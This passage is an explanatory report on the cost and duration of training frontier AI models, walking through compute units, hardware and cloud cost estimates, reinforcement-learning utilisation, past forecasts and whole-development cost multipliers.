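# What it costs and how long it takes to train frontier AI models, and how far AI assistance could reduce both

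## What training a frontier model involves and what counts as its cost

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them by running very large computations on specialised chips. The work also requires electricity, research staff and months of experiments. Developers disclose little about what they spend, so most public figures are outside estimates. Two careful estimates for the same model can differ widely because one covers a single computation and the other covers everything that led up to it.

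Training time is also ambiguous, because a model can train on chips for weeks but take many months to develop. AI companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments. How much money and time this could save depends on which costs and which period are counted.

### How developers make a model

The leading companies keep most of their development process private. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is an unusually full public account of how the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence made six language models. The largest has 375 billion parameters, which are the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training. It is smaller than most of the open models the team compares it with, but its development followed the usual order.

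Work on a frontier model begins with research and small experiments. Trying every option at full size would cost too much, so researchers test options on small models and extrapolate. The K2 Team, for instance, was considering a batch size (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments of its parameters) of about 67 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers trained small models of three sizes, each with a scaled-down version of that batch and with roughly half of that scaled-down batch, using nine candidate settings for how large each adjustment should be. If every combination ran once, this one decision took 54 runs. The smaller batch did better in most of the comparisons, and the team halved the batch size for the large model.

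At the same time, developers prepare the training data. They collect text, code and other material, remove duplicates and harmful content, and decide how much of each kind to include. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes this stage as labour-intensive. It can also take a lot of chip time, because developers now use existing models to write some of the training text. Models wrote about 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon training data.

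Pre-training comes next and takes most of the computation. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that companies plan it months ahead and reserve hardware for it.

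A training run can use machine time that contributes nothing to the finished model. The K2 Team saved a copy of its model about every 250 steps, and a monitoring program checked the training error every half hour. When the error jumped and stayed high, the team resumed training from an earlier copy and discarded steps that the chips had spent hours running.

Many developers then add a stage called mid-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that several recent coding models trained on hundreds of billions more tokens in this stage, chosen to prepare the base model for long documents and for work as an agent, a system that uses tools over many steps. The K2 Team used mid-training to increase the amount of text its largest model could handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000.

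Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a checking program or a human judge scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The K2 Team trained five copies of its largest model this way, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It then merged them into a single model, which took a few minutes, and used a last round of fine-tuning to fix the weaknesses found in testing.

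Throughout this process, developers evaluate what the model can do and whether it is safe. If the results are poor, they return to the data or do another round of post-training. Before release, engineers make the model cheaper to run and connect it to software such as a chat interface, content filters and web search. Developers continue to update the model after release, usually without repeating pre-training. Because the stages overlap and the updates continue, anyone who quotes a development time has to choose a start and an end.

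### Units for counting the computation

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Working out 2.5 × 4 + 1 takes two FLOP, a multiplication and an addition. Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites an estimate that the largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 2025.

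A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Eight chips running for three hours use 24 chip-hours, as do 24 chips running for one hour. Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so multiplying chip-hours by the hourly rental price gives an estimate of what a computation costs.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. A chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP per second that averages 300 trillion has a utilisation of 30%. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. A job at 30% utilisation needs twice as many chip-hours as the same job at 60%.

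Utilisation also differs between kinds of work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, points out that experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs, while engineers tune a final run to keep the hardware busy. A dollar spent on experiments therefore tends to buy fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on the final run, so an activity's share of a company's chip spending can differ from its share of the FLOP.

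Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If last year's methods needed 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain test score and this year's need half that, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Higher utilisation also saves chip-hours, by getting more arithmetic out of each one. The two gains multiply, so a team that doubles both needs a quarter of the chip-hours for the same result.

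### Three meanings of "the cost of training"

The narrowest meaning of training cost is the cost of the final training run, the computation that produces the released model. Denain and Wu include both pre-training and post-training, and if a company releases a base model and a fine-tuned version, they count the shared computation once. This meaning excludes the 54 small runs that may have informed the K2 Team's choice of batch size. Discarded steps are a borderline case. Estimates based on chip-hours include them, but FLOP calculations based on the finished model's size and the text it trained on miss them.

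Development cost covers the final training run plus experiments, failed runs, data, evaluation and research staff. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a study of the computation behind a model called Moshi, gives examples of how chip time is used outside the final run: debugging, unusable runs, searches for good settings, and ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one ingredient to see what it contributed.

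Estimates of development cost rarely cover every item on that list. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) includes chip time for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, as well as pay for researchers, engineers and managers, including equity. It excludes the purchase of training data, the data-centre buildings and the people who operate them. Costs shared between models are also hard to divide. Four of the six K2-Horizon models were trained on the same pre-training text, and no accounting rule determines how much of the cost of preparing it belongs to each.

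The broadest definition of training cost is a company's research budget for a year, which covers models released later, models never released, and exploratory work not tied to any model. The chip time in that budget is research compute, which is all the compute a company uses to develop models rather than serve customers. Experiment compute is research compute minus the final training runs of released models.

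Company accounts do not follow these lines exactly. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, describes the cost categories in that filing. Research and development consists mostly of compute for training and for research into new models, plus the company's internal use of its own model, Claude. Running Claude for paying customers is a separate category. Anthropic treats its chips as one shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split between the two categories. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) quotes the company as assessing compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Dividing such a research and development budget by the number of models released gives an average that may not match the cost of any of them.

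*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking a company's compute by purpose, with a separate entry for internal inference, meaning the chip time used by the company's own coding and research agents. Agents that save researchers time add to internal inference, which a cost estimate based only on training runs leaves out.

### Purchase price and amortised cost

Even the cost of a single run is commonly measured in two ways: as acquisition cost, the price of buying the hardware, or as amortised cost, the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up.

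A hypothetical developer buys a cluster of chips, servers and cables for $400 million and expects it to lose its value evenly over four years, or $100 million a year. If a training run uses the whole cluster for three months, its amortised hardware cost is $25 million, excluding electricity, while the acquisition cost is $400 million. After the run, the developer still owns the machines and can use them for experiments or to serve customers.

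Cottier and colleagues recommend amortised cost for studying the economics of building models over a long period, and acquisition cost for judging how much capital a newcomer must raise. If better methods halve the run to six weeks, its amortised cost falls to $12.5 million, but the acquisition cost stays the same. The developer gains six weeks of cluster time, which is valuable only if it has another use for the chips.

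### Staff hours, machine time and calendar months

"How long it takes" to train a model can mean staff time, machine time or calendar time. Staff time is the hours people work. Machine time is the hours chips run, counted in chip-hours. Calendar time is the days or months from the start of a project to its end.

AI assistance can change staff time, machine time and calendar time by different amounts. Suppose an engineer spends two days writing code for an experiment, 100 chips run for six days, and the engineer spends two more days studying the results. The experiment takes four days of staff time, 14,400 chip-hours and ten calendar days. If an AI assistant halves the time the engineer needs for both tasks, staff time falls to two days and calendar time to eight, while machine time stays the same. The task speed-up, which is how many times faster the assisted work goes, is 2. The project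 speed-up, which is how many times faster the whole experiment finishes, is 1.25.

Doubling the chips from 100 to 200 shortens the run to three days, if the work divides cleanly between them, and leaves the chip-hours unchanged. The engineer's work still takes four days, so the whole experiment takes seven. A more efficient algorithm does reduce the chip-hours, but the team may well use the savings to train a larger model and finish on the same date. AI assistance can even increase machine time, because researchers who write code faster have more experiments to run.

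Parallel work further weakens the connection between time saved on one task and time saved overall. The K2 Team could not merge its specialised copies until the slowest was ready. Suppose one copy needs five days of training and the others four. Halving the slowest copy's training time would bring the merger forward by only one day, while speeding up any of the others would make no difference to the date.

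Published timelines also need careful reading. The timeline in *K2-Horizon* covers only the time that training programs were running. It leaves out the gaps between stages, when the team prepared data, ran ablations or waited for machines. For reinforcement learning, it counts the longest chain of dependent runs and doesn't add up the parallel ones. The days on the chart therefore total less than the calendar time, and they can't be converted to machine time without the number of chips.

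### The order of the estimate

To estimate what AI assistance could save, we first need the cost of the final training run, and then the cost of the whole development effort. The next step is to find which stages occupy staff, which occupy chips and which delay the release. After that come measurements of how much AI speeds up particular tasks, along with the companies' own claims. Converting those speed-ups into months saved requires accounting for the project's dependencies and waiting times, and converting them into money saved requires applying them to its budget, including the cost of running the AI. Finally, the gains might compound, because faster research could produce better AI, which would speed up research again. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether that loop could keep accelerating without more staff or chips.

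## Estimating the cost of the final training run

Outsiders rarely know what a developer paid for a final training run. They can sometimes find or estimate how many chip-hours it took, but to calculate the cost they also need a price per chip-hour. Cottier and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Stanford University, estimated the cost of training the leading models of 2015 to 2023 in two ways. They added up the developer's hardware and electricity costs, and they separately looked up what a cloud company would have charged for the same chips.

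### Adding up hardware and electricity

The calculation starts with the purchase price of the hardware, which includes more than the AI chips. Each chip sits in a server with processors, memory and cables, and a fast network connects thousands of servers. Cottier and colleagues multiplied the price of a GPU (a graphics processing unit, the most common kind of AI chip) by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and by another 1.23 to cover the network. Google does not sell its own AI chips, called TPUs, so the team averaged a guess at their manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU, which came to about $5,000 a chip.

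The next step is depreciation. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more work per dollar, so the team used the historical rate of that improvement, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A chip's value therefore falls by a factor of 10^0.14, or about 1.38, each year, which leaves 72% after one year and 52% after two:

value at the start of the run = purchase cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the hardware became available)

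The loss of value during the run is its amortised hardware cost:

hardware cost ≈ value at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

In the formula, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.322 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. The formula treats the loss of value as a straight line, although the true curve flattens. For a run that lasted a whole year, it would give a loss of 32%, where the exact figure is 28%. The median run in the team's data lasted about 33 days, so the error is usually tiny. The formula needs only the total chip-hours, not the separate figures for how many chips ran and for how long.

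For example, an Nvidia A100 GPU sold for about $15,000 in 2020. Adding its share of the server (a factor of 1.66 for this chip) and of the network brings the purchase cost to about $30,600. For a run that began one year later, this hardware was worth about $22,200 at the start, and the formula gives a hardware cost of 82 cents per chip-hour.

The team also added the cost of electricity. They multiplied the server's rated power per chip by the fraction that training draws (75% for GPUs), and added an overhead for cooling and power distribution (10% in the largest companies' data centres, 25% elsewhere). They then multiplied the result by the chip-hours and the price of electricity. Assuming, for illustration, 0.8 kilowatts per chip and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would add about 5 cents an hour for an A100 in a large company's data centre.

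The results don't depend much on the depreciation rate, which looks like the weakest assumption here. When Cottier and colleagues raised it from 0.14 to 0.18, their estimates rose by 10% on average, and when they lowered it to 0.10, the estimates fell by 15%. Faster depreciation lowers a chip's value at the start of the run but increases the share of that value lost during the run, so the two effects partly cancel.

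### Renting the same chip-hours

The cloud method multiplies chip-hours by a rental price. To choose the price for each model, the team looked for the rate for renting the same type of chip from the developer's most likely provider, at about the time the developer would have obtained the hardware. They preferred the rate for a three-year commitment, because the quotes they requested showed that large customers can pay much less than the list price. The rental price already includes electricity and networking.

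On average, the cloud method gave costs about twice as high as the hardware method. An international group of researchers trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on 1.16 million A100-hours. Cottier and colleagues estimated that this cost $0.8 million by the hardware method and $2 million by the cloud method, or about $0.69 and $1.71 per chip-hour.

The gap exists mainly because frontier developers own their chips or have private deals with cloud companies, as *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) also points out. A public rental price covers costs that the hardware method leaves out, such as the data-centre building, staff, idle hours and the provider's profit. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The hardware method also counts electricity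 and the network, so it misses only part of the other 40%. Profit and discounts presumably account for much of the remaining gap.

The team could compare its estimates with a reported cost for only two large models. BLOOM's whole project had a grant of €3 million, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests the run cost about $1.2 million. That is closer to the hardware estimate than to the cloud estimate. For OPT-175B, which Meta built to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3, the training logbook recorded 793.5 hours on a cluster at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud estimate of $1.5 million was closer to that figure than the hardware estimate of $0.7 million. Neither comparison shows what a company pays when it buys or rents chips by the hundred thousand. Cottier and colleagues recommend the hardware method for frontier models where the data allow it, and using both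 methods gives at least a rough idea of how much the estimates can differ.

### Results for models released up to 2023

The team applied the hardware method to 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. From 2016, the cost of a final run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9), which doubles it about every nine months. The cloud method gave a factor of 2.5. Without the models that used TPUs, whose costs are guesses, the factor was about 3.

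GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the most expensive of the models to train, at $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. The hardware for GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million to buy, twenty times the amortised cost of the run. Across the models, AI chips made up an average of 44% of the amortised cost, the rest of the server 29%, the network 17% and electricity 9%.

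Cost estimates for individual models are uncertain. For a model trained on GPUs, the 90% range runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, which for GPT-4 is $12 million to $160 million. Chip-hours alone are uncertain by about a factor of three. The growth rate is more certain, because an error that doubles the cost estimate for every model doesn't affect it.

### From a compute estimate to dollars

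Developers of recent models seldom publish chip-hours, so estimators often begin with FLOP. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) sets out the usual approximation for pre-training:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Two of the six operations are used to predict the next token, and the other four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the formula counts only the parameters used.

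Denain and Wu then convert FLOP to money:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Suppose a run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the figure for Nvidia's H100 with 16-bit numbers. At 35% utilisation, each chip does about 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the run takes about 400 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $800 million.

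These inputs are illustrative, and the answer moves a lot when they change. Denain and Wu allow for utilisation of 15% to 35% in pre-training and for prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour:

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | Cost at $1.50 an hour | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 400 million | $0.6 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 25% | 560 million | $0.8 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion |
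| 15% | 940 million | $1.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.8 billion |

The same amount of arithmetic could thus cost $0.6 billion or $2.8 billion, even if the FLOP estimate is correct. Denain and Wu chose a low range for utilisation because they were studying Chinese companies that use the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Utilisation can also be low on newer hardware. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a measured utilisation of 21% for pre-training on Nvidia's B300 chips once the run was steady. The average was lower, at 18%, because the program ran slowly after each restart.

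Low utilisation doesn't by itself make a run expensive. The B300 has a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 21% utilisation it does more arithmetic in an hour than an H100 does at 35%, though it also costs more to buy. An estimate therefore has to use the utilisation, peak speed and price of the same chip. Combining the price of a new chip with the speed of an old one would overstate the cost.

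Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is a real counterpart to the example. Its training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. A separate Epoch AI analysis estimated that it used 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. That is about $2 an hour, as in the example, so the cost is lower than the example's $0.8 billion entirely because the estimate has fewer chip-hours. The FLOP and chip-hour estimates together imply a utilisation of 57%, far above the range in the table.

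One possible reason is that chips work faster with shorter numbers. Denain and Wu use a peak of 1.513 × 10^15 for a model that trained with 8-bit numbers, and that peak would lower Grok 4's implied utilisation to 37%. Another possible reason is that one of the two estimates is wrong. Epoch AI inferred the chip-hours from what was known about the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumed increase in scale, and it says xAI's public statements are often vague.

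Epoch AI also estimated Grok 4's cost from depreciation plus electricity, and again got $490 million. The factor of two between the methods is therefore an average for an earlier set of models, and doubling a hardware estimate or halving a rental cost won't reliably give the other figure.

### What DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million covered

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report that put the training cost of its V3 model at $5.576 million. DeepSeek used the cloud method, multiplying 2.788 million H800-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. Many readers mistook the result for the cost of creating a leading model from scratch.

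Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek stated that the figure left out earlier research and the experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. Because the figure is based only on chip-hours, it also leaves out salaries and the purchase of hardware. The company trained V3 on 2,048 chips. At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, including its share of the server and network, the cluster would have cost about $61 million.

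The $5.6 million figure is credible as the cost of V3's final run. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula above gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing that by the pre-training GPU-hours gives a utilisation of about 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak, which is good but believable, especially since DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. The run was cheap mostly because it was small. Grok 4 took about 150 times as many FLOP, and its estimated cost of $490 million is about 88 times as high.

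DeepSeek's figure can fairly be compared only with the cost of another final run, such as GPT-4's $40 million or Grok 4's $490 million. The comparison with GPT-4 is still imperfect, because its figure comes from the hardware method and would be higher at rental prices.

### How reinforcement learning upsets the calculation

Post-training took less than 0.2% of V3's chip-hours. Reinforcement learning can take far more for models that learn to reason through long chains of steps, which makes converting FLOP to dollars much less reliable.

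Reinforcement learning takes more FLOP per token than pre-training because the model first writes its attempts, called rollouts, and then learns from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts 2 FLOP per parameter for writing each token and 6 for training on it. Some methods also run every token through a reference copy of the model, to keep the new version from drifting too far from it, which adds another 2. The total is 8 or 10, compared with 6 in the pre-training formula, so applying that formula to the rollouts misses 25% to 40% of the FLOP. Outsiders also seldom know how many attempts the model made or how long they were.

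Utilisation makes a bigger difference. A model generates text one token at a time, and the chip spends most of that time fetching data from memory rather than computing. *RollPacker* (2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on 32 H800 chips, where generating the model's attempts took about 70% of the time in each training step. The attempts varied widely in length, so chips that finished early sat idle until the longest attempt in the batch was done.

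*Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports a similar share, 70% to 80% of post-training time. In one trace, chips spent an average of half their time waiting for the slowest worker. This waste grew during training because the model learned to write longer answers. Some developers reduce the waiting by letting the training program work on finished attempts while other chips write new ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the training program can still run short of finished attempts. Small experiments like these show why chips stand idle, but a frontier company with its own software may have more or less idle time.

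Denain and Wu assume a lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, but they give a range of 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Suppose half of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the example went into reinforcement learning, and chips still cost $2 an hour. Pre-training would cost $0.4 billion at 35% utilisation. Reinforcement learning would cost $0.7 billion at 20%, $1.4 billion at 10% and $2.8 billion at 5%. Under the main text's range, the whole run would therefore cost between $1.1 billion and $3.2 billion, compared with $0.8 billion if utilisation were 35% throughout. At 1%, reinforcement learning alone would cost $14 billion and occupy 800,000 chips for a year.

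In its launch presentation for Grok 4, xAI suggested, somewhat ambiguously, that the model used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. If reinforcement learning took half of the estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have needed about 350 million chip-hours even at 20% utilisation, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for the entire run. xAI may have meant that the two stages used equal chip time, in which case reinforcement learning would have used far fewer FLOP if its utilisation was low. Its software may also have been unusually efficient, or the public estimates of FLOP and chip-hours may not describe the same run.

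For a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, an estimator should therefore estimate the costs of pre-training and reinforcement learning separately, and use chip-hours rather than FLOP for reinforcement learning where possible. If only a total FLOP count is available, a cost calculated from the formula using pre-training utilisation should be treated as a low estimate.

### Estimates for current models

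The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computational resources for a frontier training run cost about $500 million, and that those for the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. The first estimate is close to Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, so it may not be independent evidence. The tenfold range in the second suggests that outsiders know little about these costs.

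Poleg's *The price of the frontier* also uses Epoch AI's estimates, charting the highest run cost in its database over time, in 2023 dollars. By July 2026 that cost had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, which would put it at about $400 million. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, puts training programmes for the 2026 generation in the hundreds of millions of dollars and projects $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. The projection appears to come from a consultancy's report and deserves less weight than an estimate whose inputs can be checked.

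Public information is scarcest for the newest models. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then a year old, as the largest known training run, so any larger run behind a 2026 model had no public compute estimate. The figures that Tom's Hardware took from Anthropic's stock-market filing don't show what it cost to train Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, because they cover all of the company's training and research together. The most expensive run therefore cost at least as much as the highest published estimate, if that estimate is accurate, and could have cost several times more.

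### How past forecasts have fared

Cottier and colleagues extrapolated their trend and expected the most expensive publicly announced model to cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. Multiplying GPT-4's $40 million by 2.4 a year for 3.8 years gives $1.1 billion. Growth rates of 2.0 and 2.9, the ends of their interval, give $0.6 billion and $2.3 billion. This range does not include uncertainty in GPT-4's cost.

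In July 2025 the trend implied a cost of about $310 million, while Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 cost $490 million. A year later the trend had reached about $740 million, but the highest published estimate had hardly changed. A billion-dollar run by early 2027 is still plausible, but no public estimate confirms one. The highest estimate may have stayed nearly flat because growth in run costs has slowed, or because developers no longer disclose enough for anyone to estimate them. The second explanation is at least as likely, given how much more the companies now spend on compute. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic used at least $5.9 billion of compute for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026, so it could have paid for a billion-dollar run.

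*Sovereign by necessity?* also cites Epoch AI for a faster growth rate of 3.5 times a year since 2020. Starting from GPT-4's cost, a training run would cost nearly $5 billion by the start of 2027 at that rate. Grok 4's cost was between the two trends, and no published estimate since then has come near the faster one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected costs to rise sooner. In an April 2024 interview that Cottier and colleagues cite, he predicted that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion on one within the following two years.

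The claim about 2024 looks too high for released models. Denain and Wu estimate that all of OpenAI's final runs that year, including GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million in total, which would rule out a $1 billion run. The figures from Tom's Hardware imply that Anthropic used $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion of compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, and a $1 billion run would have taken most of that. These estimates could have missed a run at another company, or one that never led to a release.

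The $10 billion figure is less consistent with the evidence. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including the cost of serving customers, and Epoch AI estimates its third-quarter compute spending at nearly $10 billion. A single $10 billion run would have taken more than half of the company's compute spending over those nine months.

Cottier and colleagues took Amodei to mean amortised cost. His numbers would look quite different if they were the purchase price of the hardware. The hardware for GPT-4 had already cost an estimated $800 million by 2023, and *Sovereign by necessity?* puts a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at $3 billion to $5 billion. A developer that trained a model on two or three such clusters would use about $10 billion of hardware.

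## Estimating the cost of the whole development effort

The $40 million estimate for GPT-4 leaves out the cost of OpenAI's experiments and research staff. Outsiders can estimate the full cost of development by taking the cost of one model's final run and adding the other costs, or by taking a company's total spending on research compute and working out how much went to final runs. The first method, applied to individual models, gives an estimate for development of about twice the compute of the final run, while the second, applied to OpenAI's 2024 budget, gives about ten times.

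### Starting from one model

Cottier and colleagues estimated the development costs of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. To include the compute used outside each final training run, they multiplied the run's compute by a factor with a median of 2.2 and a 90% range of 1.2 to 4.

They had little evidence for that factor, and most of it came from older models. OpenAI trained smaller versions of GPT-3 alongside the full one, which added 14% to the compute. The factor for GPT-3 must be higher than 1.14, because this count leaves out failed runs and other experiments. For BLOOM, about 63% of the compute went into smaller models, so the total was about 2.7 times the final run. OPT-175B's developers put its total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. An estimate for all of Meta's AI infrastructure gave one unit of experimentation for every two of training,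 a factor of 1.5, but it counted some tuning and retraining as training. The team set the upper end at 4, higher than any measured case, because a developer might plausibly need several large experiments before the final run.

The team then estimated the cost of research staff:

staff cost = contributors × share of full-time work × annual pay × years of development

The team counted the contributors named in the paper that announced each model. For most models, they assumed that each contributor spent between 5% and 80% of full-time hours on it, with a median of 20%. For Gemini Ultra, which listed 941 people, they varied the share by role and gave the 428 people in the most general category a median of about 1%. They used data from two pay-tracking websites to estimate annual pay, with a median of $330,000 and a 90% range of $210,000 to $690,000. The range is wide mainly because of equity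 (shares in the company), which they put at $35,000 to $490,000 a year, compared with $140,000 to $160,000 for base salary.

GPT-4 had 284 listed contributors. At the median values they amount to about 57 full-time staff, who would cost $19 million a year. If development took two years, which is an assumption made here for illustration, staff would cost about $37 million. Cottier and colleagues estimated the amortised hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development at $90 million, so staff would make up a little under 30% of the total. The team's own calculation drew each input at random from its range many times. Across the four models, it gave these shares:

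| Part of development cost | Equity included | Equity excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Electricity | 2–6% | 2–7% |

Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, 49%, which the team thought was unusual. Google's hardware cost was lower because it used its own chips instead of buying them, and the long list of contributors may have inflated the staff cost. The staff share changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost rose from $4 million to $90 million.

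These staff shares also depend on how the estimator prices the chips. Cottier and colleagues used amortised hardware costs, which were about half of rental prices on average. If compute cost twice as much and staff cost the same, the staff share would fall from 29% to 49% down to about 17% to 32%. The lower range is therefore the appropriate one for estimates based on rental prices.

### Starting from a company's research budget

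Denain and Wu compared spending on final training runs with total spending on research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Both had to disclose what they spent on research compute, and they publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate the cost of their final runs.

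A company pays for a model's compute some months before the release, so Denain and Wu compared each company's spending over a year with the models it released over a year starting one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with models released in calendar year 2025. For Z.ai, they compared spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with models released from October 2024 to September 2025. They converted each model's training FLOP to dollars and divided the total by the research spending. The last column of the table is the inverse of this share, so it can be compared with Cottier and colleagues' factor of 2.2.

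| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Research compute ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

The percentages are less precise than they look. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations with different values for utilisation, chip prices and any unknown training compute. Within each simulation, they used the same price and utilisation assumptions for all of a company's models. An error in utilisation therefore affects every model in the same direction and doesn't average out.

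MiniMax's result also depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, whose final run cost an estimated $18 million (90% range $5 million to $51 million). Excluding the Hailuo models' final runs lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2% (range 6.4% to 23.5%), which corresponds to a factor of between 4 and 16. This understates the share for the remaining models because the research total still includes Hailuo's experiments.

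Estimates of MiniMax's spending also conflict. Denain and Wu's $141 million covers twelve months, but a separate Epoch AI table gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing on research compute in the last quarter of 2024. If the nine-month figure is correct and spending was steady, twelve months would cost about $190 million and the share for final runs would be about 17%. Z.ai's share may also be too high, because its disclosed spending covers fees to outside compute providers but not hardware it owns. Both corrections would lower final runs' share of research compute, so the finding that they are a minority looks secure, though the exact shares are uncertain.

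### How a factor of two and a factor of ten can both be right

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on research compute in a year and releases two models, each with a final run that costs $50 million. Each model also needs $60 million of its own experiments and tests, so developing both takes $220 million of compute. The other $780 million goes to exploratory research, training data that many models will share, and models that the company will release later or never. The company therefore spends ten times as much on research compute as on final runs, although each model's development costs only 2.2 times as much as its final run.

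The estimates also use different units. Cottier and colleagues applied their factor to compute, and their evidence from GPT-3 and BLOOM was in FLOP, while Denain and Wu measured spending. Experiments tend to yield fewer FLOP per dollar than final runs. If their utilisation were a third as high, a company that spent $9 on experiments for every $1 on final runs would do three FLOP of experiments for each FLOP of final training. Its factor would be 10 in dollars and 4 in FLOP. Nobody has published the difference in utilisation at these companies, so the difference in units could explain much of the gap or only a little.

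The type of project matters too. Meta built OPT-175B to replicate GPT-3, so its researchers already knew roughly what they were making. In 2024, OpenAI was looking for methods that nobody had published, so more of its experiments presumably failed.

The right factor therefore depends on the question. The lower one suits a single additional model from a team that already has the knowledge and tools, while the higher one suits the cost of staying at the frontier year after year. Applying Cottier and colleagues' range to the $490 million estimate for Grok 4 gives $0.6 billion to $2 billion of development compute, with a central value of $1.1 billion. OpenAI's ratio would give about $5 billion, which is closer to a research budget than to the cost of one model. Staff costs need to cover the same projects as the compute. Adding only one model's contributors to a whole company's research compute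 would leave out the staff on its other projects.

### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

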